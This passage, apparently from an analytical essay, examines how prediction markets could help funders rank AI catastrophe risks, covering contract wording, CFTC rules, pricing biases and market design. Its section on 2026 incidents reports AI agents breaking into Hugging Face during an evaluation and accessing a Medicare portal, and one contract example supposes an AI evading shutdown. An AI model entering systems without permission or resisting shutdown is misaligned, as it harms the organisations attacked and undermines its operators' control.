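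The second and fourth assumptions are the hardest to believe for AI catastrophes. An optimist who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% may have read the same papers and still disagree, because they started from different views of how AI will develop. If most traders take their figures from the same few forecasters, 38 traders may have only three or four independent sources of information among them.

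Scoring traders against the market's closing forecast can reward agreement. The scoring rule partly protects against this because traders who all repeat the previous forecast score zero, but they can still earn money by moving together to a new one. Suppose the forecast is 10% and a fashionable essay persuades most traders that 30% is the respectable answer. A trader who privately believes 10% but expects the market to close at 30% scores about 0.15 by raising the forecast to 30%. If someone has already raised it and she moves it back to 10%, she loses about 0.15. On an ordinary contract, she would at least have a chance of being proved right by events.

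Honesty is still an equilibrium under the assumptions, meaning that a trader who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. This offers little reassurance to a funder who can't tell what traders expect of one another. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little testing of markets and surveys that work this way, with mixed results. A funder could try the method on questions that will be answered within a few months, then compare the final forecasts with the outcomes. Accurate forecasts would be encouraging, though traders may behave differently when they know that nobody can ever check the answer.

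### Two incidents from 2026

A contract on a proxy event still needs rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and two incidents this year show how much the wording of those rules matters. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI attributed it to its own agents on July 20. Another AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on June 18, but the incident became public only in September.

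Suppose a contract opened in January and paid $1 if "an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation by July 31". Each incident in the table is treated as the only one, and the Medicare access is assumed to count as a break-in.

| Wording | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in happens by July 31 | Yes | Yes, if the exchange is still accepting evidence in September |
| Someone publicly reports it by July 31 | Yes | No |
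| The developer or the victim publicly confirms it by July 31 | Probably yes | No |

Hugging Face is only "probably yes" in the last row because OpenAI found in July that its agents had likely carried out the attack. OpenAI published its technical report in August. A strict judge could decide that "likely" isn't confirmation and settle the contract as No, although most traders would by then have believed that the break-in had happened.

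With an earlier deadline, the outcomes under the three wordings would have differed more. With a July 15 deadline, "happens" would resolve Yes and "is reported" would resolve No, because Hugging Face hadn't yet disclosed the breach. With a July 18 deadline, the public knew about a breach but OpenAI hadn't yet attributed it to its agents, so the outcome would depend on whether the report had to mention AI.

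A contract that asks whether an incident "happens" by the deadline is closest to what a funder wants to know, but the exchange has to wait for incidents to be disclosed before settling it. Settling 30 days after the deadline would have missed the Medicare incident. Ninety days would have been enough, but would have tied up traders' money until late October. No waiting period will catch an incident that a company never discloses.

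A contract on whether a break-in "is reported" settles faster, but its price combines the probability that a break-in happens with the probability that it becomes public in time. If there is a 60% chance of a break-in and half of all break-ins become public in time, Yes is worth 30 cents. A funder comparing risks could then mistake a risk that often stays secret for one that is unlikely. People made ill by a pathogen go to hospitals, whereas the company running an AI agent may have the only records of what the agent did. The company may also have reasons to delay an announcement, which gives it some control over how the contract settles.

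The other words in the contract need definitions too. "AI agent" could include a program that a human hacker directs at every step. "Breaks into" might require defeating a security control, or it might also cover using an unprotected page without permission, and the choice between these definitions could decide the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a contract that excluded "authorised testing" would have led to a dispute over whether the authorisation for the test covered the attack.

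A more careful version might pay Yes if software that chose its own steps entered a computer system by July 31 without the permission of the organisation running it. The organisation would have to be independent of the software's developer and operator. The exchange would accept a statement from the developer, the victim or a government agency until October 31, and a statement that an AI agent was "likely" responsible would be enough. Under these rules, the Hugging Face case would clearly settle as Yes, and the Medicare case would too if the agent lacked permission.

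The contract would also have stopped being useful fairly quickly. Once the exchange had settled it as Yes after the Hugging Face breach, a funder could not have used its price to judge whether to expect one more such incident or fifty. A series of contracts on at least 5, 10 or 20 break-ins in a year would remain informative after the first break-in, provided the rules specified how to count an attack involving hundreds of agents.

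### What American exchanges may list

American law limits which of these contracts can trade for real money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The commission can also add similar activities to the list.

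On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will use this power. The Block reports that the agency proposed the rule in June. According to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which means February 2027 at the earliest. The agency will review contracts individually rather than ban whole subjects, as BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror?* explains.

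The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), proposes weighing factors that include whether a contract helps to discover prices and gather information, whether it threatens the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange can administer it. A funder could argue that a contract on AI-enabled attacks does well on the first factor. But FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* notes that the proposal described contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war as highly likely to be contrary to the public interest. The argument would be more likely to succeed for contracts that involve only unlawful activity.

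This is how the statutory list might apply to some possible AI contracts, with the final decision left to the agency.

| Event that the contract pays on | Listed activity it may involve |
|---|---|
| A terrorist group releases an AI-designed pathogen | Terrorism, unlawful activity |
| One country uses AI to shut down another's power grid | War, unlawful activity |
| Someone kills a head of state with an AI-guided drone | Assassination, unlawful activity |
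| Criminals use an AI agent to empty bank accounts | Unlawful activity |
| An AI agent breaks into a company without instructions | Possibly unlawful activity |
| An AI system evades its operators' attempts to shut it down for a week | Probably none |
| US unemployment passes 10% | None |
| A major AI company pauses its research | None |

The contract on an agent acting without instructions is the hardest to classify. Breaking into a computer is a crime when a person does it deliberately, but it isn't obvious that anyone has committed a crime when an agent does it and nobody intended it to. A contract on the Hugging Face breach could have raised this question. National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026) says the June proposal allowed 90 days for a review, so a contract on events in the next few months might nearly expire before traders knew whether it could continue.

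Hindustan Times reports that the final rule confirms the CFTC's view that the law doesn't allow it to examine election contracts in the same way. A contract on who wins an election could therefore trade, but one on whether somebody uses AI to rig the count would probably involve unlawful activity.

The rule is most likely to block contracts on biological misuse and deliberate cyberattacks, and least likely to block contracts on unemployment or corporate announcements. A funder relying on American exchanges could end up with good prices on contracts about economic harm and none on bioterrorism. The rule covers exchanges registered with the CFTC, so people could still forecast the missing risks on play-money sites such as Manifold.

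An exchange might avoid some of these problems by writing contracts on consequences instead of crimes. The June proposal included what the CFTC called an event-focused standard for deciding when a contract "involves" a listed activity. If the agency looks only at the event that triggers payment, a contract on any power cut that affects 10 million people for two days might be acceptable. But the contract would also pay if a storm caused the power cut, so a funder would have to estimate how much of the price was due to AI.

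Exchanges also have their own restrictions. When air strikes killed Ayatollah Khamenei, Kalshi didn't pay the full $1 on contracts that he would lose power. It settled them at the last price before his death and reimbursed fees and losses, so traders who had bought Yes below that price made a profit, but less than a full payout would have given them. A series of AI contracts with rising death-toll thresholds would run into the same policy, and contracts that never mention deaths could too. Suppose a cyberattack and a financial crash each have a 5% chance of happening, and traders expect the exchange to settle at the last price before the event if anyone dies. If four in five qualifying attacks would kill someone and the crash would kill nobody, Yes is worth about 1 cent on the attack and 5 cents on the crash.

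## Small probabilities and distant dates

A contract can trade far above the event's true probability even when everyone trusts the exchange to pay. This is most likely when the event is improbable and the closing date is years away, and most contracts on AI catastrophes would have both features. To sell such an overpriced contract, a trader has to commit almost a dollar for years to win a few cents, and she could often earn more from government bonds.

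### When correcting a price doesn't pay

Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening in the next five years and Yes costs 10 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy No for 90 cents and expects to collect 99.9 cents. But the same 90 cents in bonds paying 4% a year would grow to about 109.5 cents over the five years. She therefore doesn't trade, even though the price of Yes is a hundred times too high.

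The same comparison gives a range of prices that nobody gains by correcting. Let q be the event's true probability, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years until the contract closes. A dollar in bonds grows to (1 + r)^T over that time. Suppose traders know q, care only about expected profit, pay no fees and hold their contracts to the end. They will buy Yes only if

price < q / (1 + r)^T

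and they will sell Yes, which amounts to buying No, only if

price > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

At an interest rate of 4%, the prices between these two limits are:

| True probability | Contract closes in one year | Contract closes in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10¢ to 3.9¢ | 0.08¢ to 17.9¢ |
| 5% | 4.8¢ to 8.7¢ | 4.1¢ to 21.9¢ |

The five-year ranges overlap, so the 0.1% risk could trade at 15 cents and the 5% risk at 6 cents. A funder ranking by price would then put the 0.1% risk first, even though the other is fifty times as likely. No trader would profit from correcting either price. The one-year ranges don't overlap, so those prices would at least be in the right order.

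The prices of two risks are certain to be in the right order only if their probabilities differ by more than the interest a dollar would earn before the closing date. At 4% annual interest, that is about 1 percentage point over three months, 4 points over one year and 22 points over five years. Few pairs of catastrophe risks are likely to differ by 22 points.

A funder has to use the formulas in reverse to infer the probability from the price. If a five-year contract trades at 10 cents, the true probability could be anything from zero to 12.2%. Any five-year price below about 18 cents is compatible with a true probability of zero.

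The range extends much further above the true probability than below it because selling an unlikely event takes much more money than buying it. Suppose Yes trades at 5 cents. If that is 2 cents too low, a buyer pays 5 cents for something worth 7 and expects a 40% return. If it is 2 cents too high, a seller pays 95 cents for a No contract worth 97 and expects about 2%. Over five years, bonds would return far more than the seller's 2% but well under the buyer's 40%. The bottom of the range is lower when traders doubt that the exchange would pay after a catastrophe.

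Where the price settles within the range depends on noise traders and on people who are wrong about the risk. The price can also move without any news. The ceiling for the 0.1% risk falls from 17.9 cents with five years left to 3.9 cents with one year left. A funder who watched the price follow the ceiling down might conclude that the risk had shrunk by more than three-quarters, even if the chance of the event before the deadline was still 0.1%. A trader who sold at the first ceiling and closed her position at the second, four years later, would have earned exactly 4% a year. Closing early therefore helps her only if the price falls faster than the ceiling does.

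### Fees and the one-cent minimum

Fees widen the range further. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives Kalshi's trading fee as 0.07 × price × (1 − price) per contract, rounded up. At 4 cents, this is about a quarter of a cent. In the one-year example, the fee before rounding raises the ceiling for the 0.1% risk from 3.9 to 4.2 cents and lowers the floor for the 5% risk from 4.8 to 4.5 cents. If the exchange quotes only whole cents, the two contracts could trade at 4 and 5 cents, which would rank the risks correctly but make a funder think they were almost equal.

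The minimum price also keeps markets from pricing very small risks accurately. In the Kalshi data that Le studied, which end in December 2025, contracts traded between 1 and 99 cents. A price of 1 cent implies a 1% probability, which is ten times the true probability of a 0.1% risk and a hundred times that of a 0.01% risk, so contracts on both would trade at 1 cent.

Even at 1 cent, few people have a reason to sell. Someone who buys No on the 0.1% risk pays 99 cents plus a fee of 0.07 cents and expects to make 0.83 cents. That beats a 4% bond only if the contract closes within about 11 weeks. Kalshi's long-shot parlays have since sold for fractions of a cent, so the exchange could evidently quote finer prices for other contracts too. Finer prices would help in the last few weeks before a contract closes, but with a year or more to go, the price would have to be well above 1 cent for selling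 to beat the bond.

### Paying interest on positions

An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money that traders have in contracts. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). In February 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%.

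If the exchange pays interest, a trader gives up only the difference between that rate and what she could earn elsewhere. If bonds pay 4% and the exchange pays 3.25%, she gives up 0.75 percentage points a year. The five-year ceiling for the 0.1% risk then falls from 17.9 cents to about 3.8 cents, and the floor for the 5% risk rises to about 4.8 cents, so the ranges no longer overlap. For traders who would otherwise hold bonds, this interest has about the same effect as closing the market in one year instead of five.

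Few long-dated contracts have closed since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca tested interest payments in 400 simulated markets. In each market, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played ten traders, half told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw the results of 200 random draws from the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds, then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca varied whether the event would be decided in four days or two years, and whether the exchange paid interest at the safe asset's rate.

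| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. The effect on participation was much larger. Traders in two-year markets kept most of their money out without interest but put in more than half of it with interest.

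An extra error of 0.72 points is far smaller than the no-correction range allows. With two years to go, a 5% event could trade anywhere from 4.6 to 12.2 cents without anyone being able to profit from correcting the price, and a theoretical model that Maresca adapted predicted a price of about 11.5 cents. The error was probably small because the simulation had no gamblers or enthusiasts pushing the price away from the truth. All ten traders had good evidence and were trying to make money.

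There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. When Maresca measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the longer wait no longer had a statistically significant effect on the final price, so the estimate is somewhat fragile. Maresca also left out cautious traders, who had barely traded in trial runs, and tested no probability below 5%. The average error in the four-day markets was 2 percentage points, which would be twenty times the size of a 0.1% risk.

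Interest also can't fully compensate a trader who could buy shares instead. If she expects 10% a year from shares and the exchange pays 4%, she gives up 6 percentage points a year. Over five years, a contract on the 0.1% risk would have to trade above about 25 cents before she would sell it, compared with 38 cents if the exchange paid no interest. The interest is also less secure than a bond's, because the exchange pays it on the contracts' current value. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price halves, she earns interest on $250 instead of $500. She can also lose her whole stake, however much interest she has earned.

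### Longshot bias and how it varies by subject

Unlikely events trade above their true frequency in real markets, as this reasoning predicts. This is called longshot bias. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. They found that prices were reasonably accurate close to the deadline but too near 50% when it was far off. For markets with more than 100 days to go, the bias was between 4.7 and 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents. Some of that bias may arise because traders have less information about distant events, whereas Maresca's simulation held the amount of information constant.

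Le shows that the bias also depends heavily on what people are betting on. The study covers 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and length of time before closing, Le compared prices with outcomes and estimated a slope, b. Leaving out a second term that shifts all the estimates up or down, the correction is

true odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

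A 10-cent price implies odds of 1 to 9. The price is accurate if the slope b is 1. If b is above 1, unlikely events are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. The table uses Le's slopes for Kalshi trades made more than a month before closing.

| Subject | Slope | What a 10¢ price would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 4.8% |
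| Finance | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 10.8% |

Differences this large can reverse a ranking. Suppose a contract on AI being used to rig an election trades at 10 cents and one on an AI-driven financial crash trades at 8 cents. If traders price the first like other political contracts and the second like other financial ones, the corrected probabilities are 2.2% for the election and 5.1% for the crash, so the crash is more than twice as likely even though its contract is cheaper.

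A bias that is the same for every contract can't reverse the order of the probabilities. If both contracts had the political slope of 1.73, the corrected figures would be 2.2% and 1.4%, and rigging would still rank higher.

But even a uniform bias can change the funding order, because the funder multiplies each probability by the harm that a dollar could prevent. Suppose one risk trades at 10 cents and another at 5 cents, but a dollar spent on the second would prevent three times as much harm if the event were certain to happen. At these prices, the second risk ranks higher, by 15 to 10. Applying a slope of 1.73 to both changes the probabilities to 2.2% and 0.6%, and the first risk then ranks higher, by about 2.2 to 1.8. A bias that doubled every price wouldn't change the order, because the ratio between the prices would stay the same.

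A funder shouldn't apply Le's slopes mechanically. Many trades concern the same event, and once Le allowed for this, about half the variation between the slopes was noise. The result for politics is the most reliable. Kalshi's political contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%. The study leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where most catastrophe contracts would probably trade. It also has no category for AI, so a funder would have to guess which of the six subjects an AI contract most resembles.

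Large trades weren't a sign of accuracy either. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades, so the larger trades were made at prices further from the eventual frequencies. The difference on Polymarket was smaller and disappeared under stricter tests.

### Overbetting on Yes

Contracts about particular companies and people have a related problem. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades in 478,167 markets from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared "single-name" markets, on events such as a chief executive's departure, with "broad-based" markets, on subjects such as inflation and share indices. The single-name group included 41 markets on OpenAI's governance.

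Only 31% of the single-name markets settled as Yes, but in 60% of their trades, the person who accepted an existing offer was buying Yes. Yes can still be a good purchase if the price is low enough, so Bartlett and O'Hara compared the prices people paid, over roughly the first 80% of each market's trading, with how often those markets settled as Yes. On average, Yes was overpriced by 4.5 percentage points in 6,386 single-name markets, but by only 0.2 points in 114,802 broad-based markets.

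The single-name bias differs from ordinary longshot bias because Yes contracts were overpriced at every price level. The overpricing was worst in the middle of the range, where contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. The broad-based markets showed only a mild longshot bias.

This could also distort a ranking of AI risks. A contract on whether a named AI company will lose control of a model is closer to the single-name group, while one on unemployment is closer to the broad-based group. Suppose the first event has a 2% chance and the second a 5% chance. If the average biases applied, the contracts would trade at about 6.5 and 5.2 cents, so the less likely event would rank higher. The averages cover all price levels, so the distortion may be smaller at such low prices.

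Traders may not sell enough Yes to eliminate the overpricing because doing so is risky. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that taking the other side of every purchase of Yes in the single-name markets would have made $9.91 million before fees. But the results of this strategy varied more than three times as much from market to market as those of taking the other side of every trade, and the fifth of markets where it did worst all settled as Yes. Sellers of Yes lose most when they trade with buyers who know that the event is coming.

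The danger would probably be greater with catastrophes. A seller might collect a few cents from each of twenty contracts for years, then lose most of a dollar on several at once because one AI system caused all the events. Growth in trading hasn't removed the bias on Kalshi so far. Bartlett and O'Hara found that the tendency to bet on the wrong side in single-name markets became much stronger from late 2024, as the exchange grew.

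### Whether it happens and when

Most of these contracts are about whether something will happen by a certain date. A low price can therefore mean that traders think the event is unlikely, or that they expect it after the deadline.

The United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, Polymarket's contract on a strike by that date was trading at 20 cents. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that the contract on a strike by December 31 was trading at 75 cents at the same time. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that soon. Anyone who looked only at the February contract would have thought traders considered a strike unlikely.

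A series of contracts with different deadlines can separate the two questions:

price for a given date = chance that it happens by the last date × chance that it happens by the given date, if it happens by the last

The first part is the December price, 75%, which is the chance traders gave to a strike that year. Dividing 20 by 75 gives the second part, the roughly 27% chance they gave to a strike coming by the end of February if one came at all that year.

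The series can also provide estimates for dates that have no contract. The March 31 contract was trading at 63 cents. If we use only these prices and assume that the daily chance of a strike was constant during March, it was about 2.5% for each day that no strike had yet happened. The chance of a strike by March 7, two weeks after the prices were taken, was then about 33%. Of the three contracts, the March 31 contract was the first to close after March 7, so a reader who used it for that date would have seen 63%.

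Fan and colleagues applied this method to 338 series of contracts on geopolitical events, using Polymarket trades up to September 2026. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would. The statistical range for the timing information included zero, so the prices may have contained no information about timing.

They also checked how much warning prices gave. One day before the first public report, the most-traded contract stood at 50 cents or more for 109 of 193 geopolitical events (56%). The same was true for all 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates were known in advance. The median price the day before a military strike was only 32 cents. An AI catastrophe would also come without a published date, so a funder shouldn't count on the price to rise in time.

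Reading the whole series of contracts gave somewhat better warnings than reading a single contract. Fan and colleagues tested forecasts of whether an event would happen within seven days, setting each method to catch half of the events. About 26.5% of the warnings from the whole series were right, compared with 21.1% of those from a single contract. Even with the whole series, roughly three in four warnings were false alarms.

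For a funder, the timing can decide which grant makes sense. Suppose these prices are accurate:

| Risk | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | Chance of first happening in 2028–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10¢ | 12¢ | 2% |
| Loss of control | 3¢ | 20¢ | 17% |

If the funder saw only the 2027 contracts, it would rank cyberattacks first, which would be right for a grant that improves defences immediately. But a research project that produces nothing until the end of 2027 can only help with later events, and loss of control is more than eight times as likely as a cyberattack to happen for the first time after 2027.

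This calculation works only if the prices for distant dates are accurate, and traders have the least reason to correct those prices. If positions earn no interest, contracts on a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening within five years could trade at 1 cent for a one-year deadline and 15 cents for a five-year one. Subtracting the first price from the second would give a 14% chance of a catastrophe in years two to five, when the true figure is at most 0.1%. A series of deadlines is therefore more reliable over months than over years, which is a reason to use contracts on near misses that could happen soon.

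## Thin markets, informed traders and subsidies

A contract on a near miss that could happen within months avoids most of the problems with distant dates. Its price will still be a poor guide unless someone who knows more than the other traders can make money by correcting it. That person couldn't make money if everyone in the market were rational, started with the same beliefs and traded only for profit.

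### Why anyone informed would trade

Suppose the contract on an AI-run attack on a power grid trades at 5 cents, and all the traders agree that 5% is right given what the public knows. A specialist then gets private evidence, which is equally likely to put the chance at 8% or at 2%. If the others offer to sell Yes at 6 cents, she will buy only when her evidence points to 8%, and they will lose an average of 2 cents per contract. They should therefore ask for 8 cents, but then she gains nothing by buying. For the same reason, they should pay no more than 2 cents to buy. Nobody trades, and the specialist can't recover the cost of her research.

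Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982. As Crane and Strumpf (2026) summarize the theorem in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, rational traders who start from the same beliefs won't trade with one another. One trader's gain is another's loss, so they can't all expect to profit, and anyone who receives an offer has to wonder what the other side knows. People who worry about AI start from different beliefs than people who don't, so the two groups might still bet against each other, but neither has to learn anything new to do so.

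Noise traders, who are as likely to buy as to sell whatever the evidence, solve the specialist's problem. Suppose they place three in every four orders. Sellers can't tell the buyers apart, so the average contract they sell is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8, or 5.75 cents, and they break even at that price. The specialist makes 2.25 cents on each contract she buys. For each of those contracts, noise traders buy three and lose 0.75 cents on each, so their total loss equals her profit. If noise traders placed only one order in four, sellers would have to charge 7.25 cents and she would make 0.75 cents per contract.

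Gamblers' losses pay for informed traders' research, but gamblers mostly bet on sports. A contract on an AI system escaping its operators' control may attract very few of them, in which case a sponsor has to provide the money they would have lost.

### The informed minority on Polymarket

Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study he wrote with three colleagues, covering 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and those accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the eventual outcomes. The majority produced most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the minority's profits.

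The data cover $13.76 billion of trading on 98,906 events between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Because some accounts will make money by luck, the researchers compared each trader's record with 10,000 random simulations. LeCompte writes in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the simulations randomized the direction of trades and that the comparison covered accounts with at least 10 trades. Traders counted as skilled if their gains were too large to attribute to chance, and only 12% of the biggest winners met that standard.

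To test whether skill lasts, the researchers divided the events at random into two sets and classified traders separately on each. Of those who looked skilled on the first set, 44% also looked skilled on the second, compared with about 10% in a parallel test of mutual funds. About 60% of the winners who had looked merely lucky lost money on the second set. MEXC's *Polymarket Accuracy Driven by 3.14% of Traders, Study Finds* reports that losing persisted too, with 51% of the unskilled losers staying in that group. These rates are high, but a random division puts events from the same months in both sets, so the test doesn't show whether someone who traded well in 2023 was still trading well in 2025.

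Other researchers are less sure that the winners are good forecasters. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that traders' results persisted only modestly from month to month. Even this may come from sample selection rather than skill, for example because traders who lose and quit drop out of the later data. The successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for someone to accept them, while the unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers.

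Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes a study in which automated traders picked the right side only 49.9% of the time but made $133 million, apparently because they got better prices. They may still have known something about the events, since traders can profit while losing most of their bets. A trader who buys Yes at 5 cents whenever the true chance is 10% will lose nine bets in ten and still double her money on average. A funder should care more about whether trades bring prices closer to the true probabilities than about how often traders pick the winner.

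### Track records on questions that rarely settle

It would take a very long time to find out who is good at pricing catastrophes. The skilled Polymarket accounts traded in an average of 79 markets each, and most of those markets settled quickly enough for traders to learn from their mistakes.

Suppose a trader sells Yes at 5 cents on ten unrelated catastrophes, and none of them happens. Someone who chose sides by tossing a coin would match her record only once in 1,024 attempts, so a test that randomises the direction of trades would suggest she was skilled. But if each catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening, a trader with no special knowledge who sold Yes on all ten would have a 60% chance of the same record.

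A better test is how likely her record would be if the prices were right. For that probability to fall below 5%, someone betting at even odds needs five wins in a row, someone selling at 5 cents needs 59 contracts in a row to settle as No, and someone selling at 1 cent needs 299. Even if the seller at 5 cents is right that the true chance is 1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of her 59 events happens and her record fails the test.

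Traders could bring skills from other subjects instead. IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), the researchers' summary of the Polymarket study, describes the informed minority as reacting to public news, removing contradictions between prices and betting against the crowd's mistakes. Skill at removing contradictions would carry over well, because a trader doesn't need to know anything about AI to spot a contradiction like the one between Manifold's two markets on deaths from AI.

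Fast reactions to news would carry over less well to markets on AI risks. MEXC reports that only the skilled group consistently traded in the right direction around interest-rate decisions and company earnings. These happen on published dates and produce a number that anyone can compare with expectations, whereas a new safety evaluation of an AI model is harder to turn into a probability. Betting against the crowd also requires enough other traders to bet against. Contracts on break-ins by AI agents look the most promising, since they could settle often enough for traders to build a track record.

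### Whether more money makes prices more accurate

If informed traders need a chance to win other people's money, heavily traded contracts should have more accurate prices. The 2024 US elections are the best available test of this, and researchers have drawn different conclusions from them.

*Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, analysed more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the campaign. According to Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026), the study found that the most visible exchange, which also had the deepest trading, was the least accurate. *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026), a promotional article by PredictStreet, says that PredictIt did best, with 93% of its markets predicting the right outcome. PredictIt was much smaller and limited each trader to investing $850 in a contract.

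A count of correct predictions can mislead when exchanges list different contracts. Suppose two exchanges price every contract accurately, but one lists only safe seats, with every favourite at 95 cents, and the other lists only close races, with every favourite at 55 cents. The favourites will win about 95% of the time on the first exchange and about 55% of the time on the second.

Crane and Strumpf score each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives some of their results and includes FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site that relied heavily on polls, for comparison.

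| Contracts | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.261 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 |

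The scores are comparable only within a row, because some races were much easier to predict than others. Polymarket, the biggest exchange, had the best score in the national race. PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than the other markets but better than the forecasts based on polls.

The national race had only one outcome, though. Polymarket's average price for a Trump victory in the final month was 59.5 cents, while the poll-based forecasts were at 50% or 51%. Trump won, so the forecast that gave him the highest chance scored best. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35, worse than the poll-based forecasts at about 0.25. The state results are only a partial check, because a polling error in one state usually appears in others too.

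The thinnest contracts, Kalshi's House district markets, had prices that were barely better than answering 50% every time, and they beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked against Kalshi, before fees. But if she had accounted for a tenth of all the trading, she would have staked only about $24,000 and made about $14,000 across all 24 districts, so anyone who had to build a forecasting model first would probably have lost money.

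Crane and Strumpf consider their sample too small to separate the effect of thin trading on the errors from that of a bad week, and the district contracts opened only six days before the election. But the result should worry anyone who relies on current AI prices. By early 2026, about $507,000 had gone into the contracts on when OpenAI would achieve AGI, which is close to the total for control of the House, although exchanges don't all count volume in the same way.

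How informative a price is depends on who is trading as well as how much. On Kalshi in 2024, about 5% of traders made more than 100 trades, and they accounted for 93% of the volume. Customers who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns. This resembles the pattern on Polymarket. It also fits the economist Siemroth's proposed explanation that traders with more money have more reason to do research, because they can bet more on what they find, and that their larger bets move the price further.

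On that view, limits on what each person can stake reduce accuracy. PredictIt's $850 cap may explain why its price for Trump averaged 53 cents in the final month, when prices on other markets were between 57 and 60 cents. A funder that set a similar cap on AI contracts would be offering specialists a few hundred dollars for weeks of work.

### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

A sponsor can reward informed traders without waiting for gamblers. Robin Hanson, who suggested the refuge tickets, designed a market maker for this called the logarithmic market scoring rule, a program that will always buy or sell contracts on every outcome. A specialist can therefore trade even if nobody else is in the market.

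The program keeps track of q_i, the number of contracts it has sold on each outcome i. It charges traders according to a cost function:

C = b × ln(sum of exp(q_i / b))

A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many contracts people can buy before the price moves much. The price of outcome i at any moment is the rate at which C rises as the program sells more contracts on it:

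price of outcome i = exp(q_i / b) / (sum of exp(q_j / b) over all outcomes j)

These prices always add up to $1. With two outcomes and no sales yet, Yes and No both cost 50 cents.

Suppose b is $10,000 and a trader believes the chance of Yes is 70%. She buys until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes 8,473 contracts. C rises from $6,931 to $12,040, so she pays about $5,108, or 60 cents per contract. If the event happens, she collects $8,473 and makes $3,365; otherwise, she loses the $5,108. She therefore expects to make 0.70 × $3,365 − 0.30 × $5,108, or about $823.

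The sponsor knows in advance how much it could lose. C starts at b × ln(n), where n is the number of outcomes, because every q_i starts at zero. If outcome i happens, the sponsor pays out q_i dollars and keeps what traders paid, which is the current C minus the starting C. The current C is always larger than q_i, so the sponsor cannot lose more than the starting C. With b at $10,000 and two outcomes, the most it can lose is $10,000 × ln(2), or $6,931, however many people trade.

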